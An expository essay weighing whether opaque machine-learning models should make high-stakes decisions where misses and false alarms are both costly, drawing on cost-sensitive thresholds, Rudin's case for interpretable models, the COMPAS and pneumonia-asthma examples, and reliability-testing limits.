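# Should opaque learned systems decide when both false positives and false negatives are costly?

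## Two costly errors and what makes a model opaque

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Radiologists use learned systems to look for cancer in scans, carmakers use them to decide when a car should brake, and engine makers use them to look for damage in turbine blades. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow the path from input to output well enough to check it. In these fields, both false negatives and false positives can do serious harm. A missed tumour can kill the patient, and a false alarm can send a healthy person into surgery. A car that fails to detect an obstacle can drive into it, and one that brakes hard for nothing can be hit from behind. Engineers, doctors, statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether opaque learned systems should make such decisions,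 partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they disagree about what counts as a good reason to trust a machine.

### Counting the errors

A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. In a false positive, or false alarm, the system reports a condition that is absent. In a false negative, or miss, it fails to report a condition that is present. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system catches, and specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it clears. The base rate is the share of all cases with the condition.

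If a system with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have, it will catch 95 of the 100 sick people and miss 5. It will also clear 9,405 of the 9,900 healthy people and raise false alarms on the other 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are correct, so someone who gets an alarm has about a 16% chance of having the disease. This happens even when the test works as specified, because healthy people outnumber sick people 99 to 1, and a 5% error rate among the healthy produces far more false alarms than true ones.

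Plain accuracy is a poor guide here. The system above is right in 95% of cases, but a rule that never raises an alarm is right in 99%.

### Pricing the errors

Let C_FN be the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. With a base rate b, the expected cost of each case is

b × (1 − sensitivity) × C_FN + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity) × C_FP.

Most learned models produce a probability or a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the best choice from the costs. If the probability of the condition is p, raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the alarm is wrong with probability 1 − p. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alarm is the cheaper course when p exceeds

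C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally costly and 10% when a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm. With a 10% threshold, it can make sense to act even when the condition is probably absent. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate. The costs need not be money; Elkan also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

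With the cost of a miss now set at £100,000, we can compare the original setting with a laxer threshold that raises sensitivity to 99% but lowers specificity to 85%. We can also include two trivial rules, never raising the alarm and always raising it.

| Setting, for 10,000 cases | Misses | False alarms | Total if a false alarm costs £10 | Total if a false alarm costs £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
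| Never raise the alarm | 100 | 0 | £10,000,000 | £10,000,000 |
| 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 5 | 495 | £504,950 | £5,450,000 |
| 99% sensitivity, 85% specificity | 1 | 1,485 | £114,850 | £14,950,000 |
| Always raise the alarm | 0 | 9,900 | £99,000 | £99,000,000 |

The laxer setting prevents four misses, which would have cost £400,000, and adds 990 false alarms, so it saves money if a false alarm costs less than about £404. If a false alarm costs £10, the laxer setting cuts the total cost by more than three quarters, though treating everybody without the model would cost even less. If a false alarm costs £10,000, the laxer setting nearly triples the total cost, and the hospital would do better to switch the model off.

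The rule works only if the probabilities are right. A model is well calibrated when, of the cases to which it gives 80%, about 80% turn out positive. Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that methods which set the threshold by this formula depend on accurate probabilities. An alternative they describe needs only a correct ranking of the cases, and finds the cut-off with the lowest cost by trial on the training data. A change in the base rate is enough to spoil calibration. Suppose developers train a model on data in which half the cases are positive, and a clinic then uses it where 1% are. Elkan proved how to correct the output when only the base rate has changed, and the correction turns 80% into about 4%. If a false alarm costs £10,000, the threshold is 9.1%, so only the uncorrected model would raise an alarm.

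For this reason, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which reviews 32 measures, recommends that developers report how well a model separates positives from negatives, how well calibrated it is, and how clinically useful it is given the costs of the errors. It also recommends plotting the probabilities the model gave each group.

### When both errors are dear

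Suppose that a false alarm also costs £100,000, as it might if an alarm led straight to major surgery. The 95/95 setting now costs £50 million, five times as much as never raising the alarm. The best threshold is 50%. If the scores of the sick and the healthy follow two bell curves of equal width, the model at that threshold misses about 40 of the 100 sick cases and raises about 12 false alarms. That costs £5.2 million, roughly half the cost of never raising the alarm. A weaker model, with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity at its balanced setting, catches only about 3 of the 100 at its best threshold and costs about 1% less than never raising the alarm.

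Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Severe Class Imbalance*, studied this effect more generally. They measured how much of the cost a model removes compared with a trivial rule that always gives whichever answer has the lower cost. For normally distributed data, they used the best classifiers mathematically possible. One that removes 80% of the cost when the two sides balance removes half at an imbalance of about 10 to 1 and a quarter at about 50 to 1. Two weaker ones are almost indistinguishable from the trivial rule by 20 to 1. The reduction in cost was smaller when the data had more extreme values, or when a practical algorithm replaced the ideal one. If the data are noisy, a better learning method cannot overcome this limit, because the ideal classifier already uses all the information in the data.

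Missing a rare condition is usually more costly than a false alarm, which helps offset the condition's rarity. Drummond and Holte's measure of imbalance combines rarity with cost, so if healthy cases outnumber sick ones 100 to 1 but a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the two cancel. The result is many false alarms, and *Learning to Live With False Alarms* concludes that users must accept them. That solution fails when false alarms are costly too. Moving the threshold then only trades one costly error for another, and a weak model has no good threshold.

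One remaining remedy is to improve discrimination by using a sharper sensor, gathering more informative data, or asking an easier question. For wheel failures in trains, Drummond and Holte suggest predicting a failure somewhere on an axle or carriage rather than on a particular wheel, since the coarser prediction keeps most of the benefit and the classes are far less imbalanced. The other remedy is to allow a third answer besides yes and no, such as abstention, in which the model refers a doubtful case to someone or something else instead of deciding it.

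### Whether some errors are too dear for machine learning

Safaei and Assadi (2020) draw a more sweeping conclusion in *Regularization and False Alarms Quantification*. They argue that machine learning is of little use where the cost of an error is intolerable or where nobody can quantify it. Many training methods minimise the model's error plus a penalty for complexity, weighted by a number, λ. Safaei and Assadi divide through by λ, which puts a weight γ = 1/λ on the error term, and they read γ as the cost of one error. When γ is close to zero, as with film recommendations, a mistake hardly matters and a simple rule will do. They say the model is practically useless when γ approaches infinity, and that machine learning is useful between these extremes.

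Their example of infinite γ is a model that looks for signs of failure in aircraft engines. A false positive grounds an aircraft at great expense, and a false negative may lead to a crash. Decision makers therefore "cannot solely rely on the performance of ML models" and must consult human experts, so the model often saves little labour or time.

The example is a good one, but the argument confuses a high cost with an infinite one. People can still include a high cost in a calculation. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) does this for death, and its current figure for weighing reductions in fatal risk is $14.2 million per statistical life. People may dislike that figure, but an agency that treated the cost of a death as infinite could never approve a road, because every road carries some risk of death.

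The decision also doesn't require a price for each error. The best threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so multiplying both by a thousand wouldn't change it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), a paper on evaluating diagnostic tests, shows how to get the ratio without asking anyone about money. Its example is a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not at a lower one. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. People may disagree about the ratio, as a patient and a surgeon might, but an inspector who passes or scraps a blade has also settled on one, without writing it down.

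The mathematics does not support the conclusion either. Dividing by λ is valid algebra, but treating the result as a measure of how serious a mistake is requires an interpretation. Engineers commonly choose the λ that gives the fewest errors on data held back from training, and a model for life-and-death decisions needs that protection against overfitting as much as any other.

The answer also depends on what the machine would replace. On 13 February 2018 a fan blade broke in the right engine of a United Airlines Boeing 777 on its way to Honolulu. Pratt & Whitney, the engine's maker, had inspected that blade in 2010 and 2015, using a method in which sound makes the sides of a crack rub together and a thermal camera detects the heat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021), both inspections showed a spot where the crack began. Both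 times the inspector attributed it to the paint used in the process and returned the blade to service. The two inspectors had each received about 40 hours of on-the-job training, whereas certification in ordinary ultrasonic inspection takes 40 hours in a classroom and 1,600 hours of practice. Managers had kept them out of a training course so that they could clear a backlog. The engineers who examined the blades they rejected never told them which rejections were false positives, so the inspectors could not learn their false-positive rate.

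Three years later a blade failed on another United 777, shortly after take-off from Denver. The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 328 Boeing 777 Engine* lists among the contributing causes inadequate inspection that missed low-level signs of cracking. Nobody on either flight was hurt. Neither case shows that a learned model would have caught the cracks, but Safaei and Assadi would return the decision to expert judgement, whose own error rates had not been measured.

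The engine maker GE Aerospace (2025) gives technicians a learned system that guides them to the images of turbine blades they should review. The company says that on one engine type, over about three years, the tool halved inspection times and improved accuracy, but it published no miss or false-alarm rates with the claim. Technicians remain part of the inspection, as Safaei and Assadi asked.

A narrower version of their worry is still justified. Expected cost is a cost multiplied by a rate, and for rare conditions the rate is often harder to find, so an operator can know exactly what a miss costs and have very little idea how many there are. Harang's *What is deep learning good for* (2024), a practitioner's checklist, starts with the rule that errors must have an extremely low cost, but it also recommends a base rate as close to even as possible. The reason comes from malware detection,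 where nearly everything is harmless and analysts would have to verify thousands or even millions of samples to find one that the model missed. In the example of 10,000 cases, 5 misses lie among 9,410 cleared cases, so a hospital would have to re-examine about 1,900 cleared patients for each miss it found.

### What makes a model opaque

If outcomes are hard to count, the natural alternative is to look inside the model and check its reasoning. Whether this is possible depends on why the model is opaque. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep the workings secret. The people affected may lack the technical training to understand them. Or the model may be so large, and learned in such a way, that even an expert with full access can't follow its calculations. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, and education or a hired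 specialist makes up for the lack of training, but neither reduces complexity. Complexity is the source of opacity that matters most here, because a firm can fully interpret a simple model that it keeps secret, such as a list of six rules.

An interpretable model is one whose actual calculation a person can read and check, such as a short list of rules. A model's type does not determine whether it is interpretable. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) offers a strict test, which is whether a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. A rule list with thousands of entries or a very deep decision tree fails this test, and a compact neural network may come closer to passing. A weaker test is whether each part of the model has a plain meaning, but Lipton warns that these meanings can mislead. In a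 simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity, so a reader who took a positive weight at face value might conclude that vaccines cause flu.

Unlike an interpretable model, a model with a post-hoc explanation stays opaque, and a separate method explains its output afterwards. The explanation may be a plain-language sentence, a set of similar past cases, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that would most change the answer if they changed. Such explanations can be useful, and they don't reduce the model's accuracy because they leave it unchanged, but they can also be plausible and wrong. Lipton notes that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map, and that a method tuned to satisfy its audience may produce misleading explanations. Something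 similar is true of people, who may make a decision by one process and explain it by another.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that even a model with readable labels may not show what its parts represent. Consider a small diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which wets the pavement and makes it slippery. Replacing "season" and "rain" with random strings would not change what the model computes, because the mathematics doesn't use the words. Wentworth thinks interpretability is all about the link between a model's internal quantities and things in the world, which a label does not establish. Wentworth argues that checking whether a node labelled "tree" really tracks trees is the same problem as checking a neuron in a neural network. With an unlabelled network, it is at least obvious that we don't know what the parts represent.

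The inspection record of the Honolulu blade supports this. The inspector annotated a crack with a single legible word, "paint".

Still, the objection has less force against small hand-built models, because their labels usually come from sources people can inspect, such as a calendar for the season or a valve sensor for the sprinkler. Readers can also foresee some of a readable model's errors. If a tree detector works by looking for green pixels, anyone who reads the rule can tell that it will fail in autumn. Size matters too, since a person can check five labels against the world in an afternoon, but not a billion. Readability therefore makes it possible to check small models, though someone still has to do the checking.

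### How much to delegate

"Using" a learned system can mean letting it advise a person who makes the decision, letting it decide while a person reviews the decision and can overturn it, or letting it decide alone. Regulators and professional bodies make similar distinctions. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes between AI that assists people, AI that makes automatic decisions under human oversight, and advanced automation with limited or no human intervention in real time. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's guide to describing AI services in its procedure codes, classifies these services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous.

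The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, an earlier text of the same appendix, divides autonomous systems into three levels. At the lowest, the system reaches a conclusion, but a clinician must act to put it into effect. At the middle level, the system starts the process and alerts a clinician, who can override it. At the highest, the system starts treatment, which continues unless a clinician takes the initiative to object. The levels differ in what happens when the clinician does nothing, which may be the most common case when the clinician is busy. Safaei and Assadi's argument is strongest against systems that decide alone, and much weaker against a tool that shows a technician where to look.

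Four positions dominate the debate over how far to rely on opaque models. Some people, most prominently the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, would allow only interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, because they think explaining an opaque model afterwards is no substitute for a model people can read. Others distrust any system whose only justification is that it did well in tests. A third group considers a proven record of good results reason enough to rely on a system, even if nobody understands how it works. A fourth accepts opaque models when a separate guard can override them and doubtful cases go elsewhere.

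## The case for using only interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models roughly as follows.

Premise 1: A post-hoc explanation cannot fully match the model it explains.

Premise 2: Opaque models are hard to troubleshoot, and hard to combine with facts that are not in the data.

Premise 3: An interpretable model can usually match an opaque one in accuracy, at least where the data consist of meaningful measurements.

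Conclusion: High-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

### Explanations and outside facts

An explanation that reproduced everything a model computes would be a readable version of that model and could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time. A user can find the 10% of cases where it is wrong by running both and comparing the answers. An explanation that matches the model's answer but gives the wrong reason for it is harder to notice.

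Rudin thinks this misled the news organisation ProPublica. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts and parole boards use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, reply that the score seems to depend on age along a curve, which a linear formula can't fit. They say that when they allowed for the curve and used machine learning, they found no evidence for ProPublica's claim.

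An explanation can also be correct but give too little detail to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same because such maps tend to highlight edges.

Still, explanations can help to find faults. Rudin discusses a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which marks the type of X-ray machine, and accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. So the premise shows only that a judge or a doctor can't rely on an explanation to know that the model reached a particular answer for the stated reason. This limit applies even if people use explanations well.

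The premise about outside facts is easier to accept. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. By contrast, Rudin and Carlson describe a score for predicting seizures in intensive care that has six items, such as a previous seizure, each worth one or two points. The risk is under 5% at zero points and about 95% at six or more. A doctor who knows something else about the patient can see whether the score already includes it.

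Rudin and Carlson also explain why they hold these decisions to a higher standard than advertising or handwriting recognition: "even one false negative or one false positive could be too many". A dangerous person may get bail, or a reliable one may be denied a loan. This makes more sense as a reason to want each decision to be checkable than as a literal limit on errors, which would rule out interpretable models too. A prisoner can dispute a wrong entry on a form, but can't use an average error rate to challenge a decision.

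### COMPAS and the three-rule list

Rudin's main example compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items, with this list:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

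An algorithm called CORELS found the rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list that minimises the share of people misclassified plus a penalty, λ, for every rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, but CORELS uses theorems to discard most of them, and it found the best list in under a minute. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar false positive and false negative rates.

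A simple rule can perform as well as COMPAS without either being a good predictor of rearrest. Researchers often measure a model by its AUC, which here is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random person who was arrested again than to a random person who wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) lists an AUC of 0.65 for both COMPAS and a simple rule based on age and prior crimes.

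The length of the COMPAS form also creates errors. Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, for a form with 130 entries, compared with about 3% for a form with three. In a talk of the same title, Rudin (2021) describes the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score.

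However, this calculation estimates how many forms contain a mistake, not how many decisions are wrong. One slip among 130 entries may barely change the score, while a wrong age or number of offences can reverse the three-rule list's prediction. The advantages of the short form are that mistakes are rarer and the prisoner can find them.

COMPAS is also an odd example for this debate because it isn't a learned system. Experts designed it, and Rudin notes that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it, so its opacity comes from secrecy rather than complexity. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that courts and regulators shouldn't take claims of trade secrecy at face value, since a company can use secrecy to hide a poor product. A company can publish its error rates without revealing its design, and they propose that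 a lopsided pattern of errors, such as many more false positives than false negatives, should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure.

The example shows that a model using 130 items can perform only slightly better than one using three, and that a seller may have no reason to mention this. It doesn't show what people should do when a large network clearly outperforms every model they can interpret.

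### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia study is a better test, because it involved learned models and a real choice about whether to use them. In the mid-1990s a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A high-risk patient sent home might die, and an unnecessary hospital stay costs money and is itself dangerous, particularly for people with weak immune systems. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and applies newer methods to the data.

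The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that weights each input and adds up the results. The team also tested a method that learns readable rules, and it produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia. Yet according to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they thought that asthmatics probably did die of pneumonia less often than other patients. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well enough to more than offset their added risk. A model that used this pattern to decide admissions could send asthmatics home because earlier asthmatics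 had survived in intensive care.

Nobody could read the neural networks, but the team felt sure that they had learned from the same data that asthma lowers risk. The team knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but it rejected the networks because it couldn't tell what else they had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

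The 2015 model of Caruana and colleagues has a curve for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the predicted risk, and adds up these contributions. It also has heat maps for a few pairs of inputs. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, and the model had 56 charts, few enough for a doctor to look through. The charts showed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. Caruana and colleagues could remove or redraw a misleading chart.

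This supports the earlier team's caution about the networks. It also shows that one readable model was not enough to find every problem, since the 1990s rules revealed the one involving asthma but missed the other two.

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues instead that the asthma pattern is correct as a prediction of who dies under ordinary medical care, which is what the data recorded. A hospital could use such a model to find patients who do badly under ordinary care and might need more. But it would be a mistake to use the model to predict who would die without care, because treatment affected the outcome of every patient in the data. London argues that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthmatics are in great danger outside intensive care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) similarly predicts that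 adding a missing feature closely correlated with asthma, and retraining, would probably reverse the asthma effect.

London argues that developers should work out which question their data can answer, test the model on that question, and restrict it to that use. Interpretability may even do harm if users mistake a plausible association for a cause.

Caruana agrees with much of this, and says that the model suits an insurer forecasting deaths but not a hospital deciding whom to admit. But he adds that deleting the asthma variable from the data doesn't solve the problem. One likely reason is that related inputs, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, would carry much of the same information. He recommends keeping variables like asthma in a model that people can read and edit.

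London is right about where the fault lay, but his advice only helps if somebody notices that the data are wrong for the question. An ordinary test would not have revealed this. The patients held back for testing had received the same intensive care as those used for training, so the asthma pattern would have improved the network's test score. London does recommend trials before clinical use, and a trial in which the model influenced admissions might have exposed the problem, but it would have put asthmatics at risk. With the readable rule, the problem could be seen before any patient faced that risk.

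The interpretable model has limits too. Doctors caught the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but they would miss a misleading curve that looked sensible. Correcting the rule also requires an educated guess, because most asthmatics received aggressive care and the records contain little evidence of how they would have fared without it. The corrected model would probably do worse on the test patients, because the pattern removed from it was true of them.

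### Whether interpretable models are as accurate

Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on the pneumonia data and on a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC.

| Method | Readable in principle? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Curves | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
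| Curves and heat maps | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (a weighted sum of many trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The interpretable model lost no accuracy on pneumonia and almost none on readmission. But the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues examined its predictions for three patients, looking at the six terms that added most to each patient's risk, rather than the whole model. A model of this size is too long to work through by hand, so it fails Lipton's strict test. It is still easier to inspect than a thousand boosted trees, but it is less interpretable than the pneumonia model, which could be read as 56 charts.

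Other comparisons on tables of meaningful measurements mostly support Rudin's view. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked for an opaque model with an explanation. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. *A Factored Generalized Additive Model for Clinical Decision Support* (Cui, Fritz and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that predicted kidney injury and respiratory failure after surgery better than random forests and a deep network. But the model was only partly interpretable, because it kept simple curves for chosen inputs and let the patient's fixed characteristics interact in more complex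 ways.

One exception is *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), a study of childhood asthma attacks in coastal Virginia. A neural network was more accurate there than the sparse models, which keep only a few terms, but the sparse models were still useful for understanding the data. A standard linear model had made sulphur dioxide look protective, while the sparse models did not. Their terms for the combined effects of sulphur dioxide with temperature and other pollutants suggested part of the reason.

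Rudin offers a theoretical reason why accurate simple models should be common. It relies on the Rashomon set, a name taken from Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Given a family of models F and a tolerance ε, the set contains every model whose error is within ε of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

When data are limited, many different models fit them almost equally well. If this set of models is large and varied, some are probably close to a simple function, so the set probably contains a simple model too. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, because very different algorithms often get similar scores on the same data.

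This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Engineers can train an image network many times from different random starting points and get many networks of nearly equal accuracy, none of which anyone can interpret. If the tolerance ε is one percentage point, a model in the set can make 100 more errors than the best one in 10,000 cases, which comes to £10 million if each error costs £100,000. Two models with the same error rate can also disagree about an individual patient. Rudin sees this variety as an opportunity for experts to choose a model they understand, but their choice may also determine whether a patient has an operation.

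### Images, sound and text

The accuracy premise is much weaker for raw images, sound and text. An earlier workshop version of the argument, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), made an explicit exception for image processing, speech and some language tasks. The later version acknowledges large gains from deep learning in computer vision and presents networks designed to be interpretable as a promising alternative.

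Rudin and Carlson explain that a patient's age or blood pressure means something by itself but a single pixel doesn't, so a network has to build useful features, such as edges and textures, from neighbouring pixels. Logistic regression with one weight per pixel can distinguish a handwritten 0 from a 1, but shifting the image slightly can ruin the result. On ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, Lukas lists scores of 0.58 for an older, simpler method and 0.91 for a modern network.

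This exception covers many decisions in which both errors are costly. Models that detect tumours on scans, obstacles in front of a car or cracks in thermal images of fan blades all take pixels as input.

Rudin's most developed answer is a network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with typical examples from that species, then adds up the similarities, giving each a weight. These comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards, and Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

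However, the network also learns how to measure similarity, and it does this in opaque layers. A radiologist could see that the model had matched a shadow with an earlier tumour, but not why the two scored as similar. The display might look just as convincing if the match were based on the brand of scanner. These networks are interpretable in Rudin's broad sense, in which designers constrain a model's form to suit the field. Only the last step is interpretable in the stricter sense that a person can read and check the calculation.

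Some newer designs also try to give the inner layers a clear purpose. Lukas recommends CRATE, a version of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Its designers derived the layers from an explicit mathematical goal of keeping different classes far apart while describing the data as briefly as possible. An engineer can state what each layer is for, but not what the model has learned about tumours through its millions of trained parameters. Lukas also leaves open whether the design reliably prevents overfitting in practice. He also recommends TabPFN, a transformer pre-trained on artificial tables, which a doctor would find no easier to follow than other transformers. If "interpretable" is defined this loosely, a rule requiring interpretable models could permit almost any model.

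### Whether simple models hold up better

An opaque model that performs better at first may not keep its advantage. Lukas argues that complex models do badly when the world changes, because they fit details of the training data that soon stop being true. Lukas scores a field from 0 to 5 on whether its patterns change over time, whether models transfer between institutions, how much data there is for the complexity of the problem, how reliable the labels are, and how well people understand the causes. Lukas recommends a simple model for fields that score 3 or more. The recommendations matched the better type of model in 13 of 15 fields.

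This is less impressive than it sounds, because in the changing fields Lukas normally counts the model whose performance falls less as the winner, even if the other one remains more accurate. In the intensive care example, Lukas trained a neural network and a logistic regression with nine inputs on hospital records from 2008 to 2014 and tested them on later patients. The network's AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.740 in 2015–16 and was 0.760 in 2017–19. The logistic regression's AUC went from 0.733 to 0.716 and then 0.739. Lukas declares the logistic regression the winner, although the network was more accurate in every period. Part of the network's fall is probably due to overfitting rather than changes in the hospital, since 0.954 was its score on the period it had trained on.

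Lukas counts eight wins for simple models among ten changing fields. These include intensive care, the tie on predicting rearrest, and a lead of 0.674 to 0.671 on loan defaults. In the remaining five, including sepsis and hospital readmission, the simple model did score higher on the new data. The other five agreements come from protein structure, weather, photographs, board games and translation, where few people would have expected a simple model to win.

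Lukas calls the comparison exploratory, says the fields were chosen to range from stable to changing, and acknowledges that the criteria leave out areas where complex models clearly win. Lukas also argues that publication bias favours complex models, so simple ones may compare better than published results show, but doesn't measure this. The evidence is enough to justify testing a simple model on later data before buying a complex one, as Lukas also recommends, but not enough to justify assuming the result.

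Rudin's policy proposals are more cautious than the paper's title suggests. One would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both are reasonable for tables of meaningful measurements, where a good interpretable model often exists and a seller may have little incentive to look for it. But neither covers the case where the opaque model is better. If the scores of the intensive-care models in 2015–16 follow bell curves of equal width, and each model raises false alarms on 20% of the patients who survive, the network would flag about 53 of every 100 patients who die and the simple model about 49. A hospital that chose the simple model would get about four fewer warnings per hundred deaths in exchange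 for being able to check the model's reasoning.

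## The case that testing alone cannot justify trust

A hospital that preferred the more accurate opaque model could cite the model's test results. Reliability engineers, who judge whether flight controls and reactor shutdown systems are safe enough to use, accept such results as sufficient for some tasks but not others. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the engineers' argument to learned systems.

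1. Some tasks need failure rates so low that nobody could run enough tests to demonstrate them.
2. Confidence in such a rate must therefore come mostly from understanding the design well enough to believe that it contains few faults or none.
3. Nobody understands an opaque learned model that well.
4. So nobody can justify a claim that an opaque learned model meets such a rate.

A model may be more reliable than anyone can justify claiming. It might fail less than once in a billion hours, but its makers wouldn't know that until it had been in use for a very long time.

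### How little a clean test shows

The mathematics comes from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Assume that it fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so that its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt), and that before the test the observer considers every value of λ equally plausible. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, then gives each value of λ the weight t₀e^(−λt₀), which makes high rates less and less plausible as the clean hours accumulate. Averaging the chance of survival over these weights gives

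P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. Testers would need to observe a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

Regulators require catastrophic failures in airliners, meaning those that would prevent safe flight and landing, to be so unlikely that none is expected while any aircraft of that type is in service. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that all the aircraft of one type make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is about one failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. A billion hours is about 115,000 years, so testing a system for that long would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running day and night.

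Littlewood and Strigini admit that observers rarely start with no opinion about the failure rate, so they also consider one who has an opinion. The system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. They find that a 1,000-hour test can satisfy the observer of this only if the observer was almost satisfied beforehand. In one of their examples, the test raises the observer's estimate of that chance from 46% to 50%.

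Fixing the faults found during testing doesn't make testing sufficient either. In one military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability improved less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Engineers find and remove the faults that often cause failures early on, which leaves those that rarely do. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

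### Fixed test sets and two kinds of error

Developers usually test a learned model on a fixed set of cases, such as 3,000 scans. If the model errs on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. A model that makes no errors in 3,000 cases therefore has an error rate below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. "Confidence" here means that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run.

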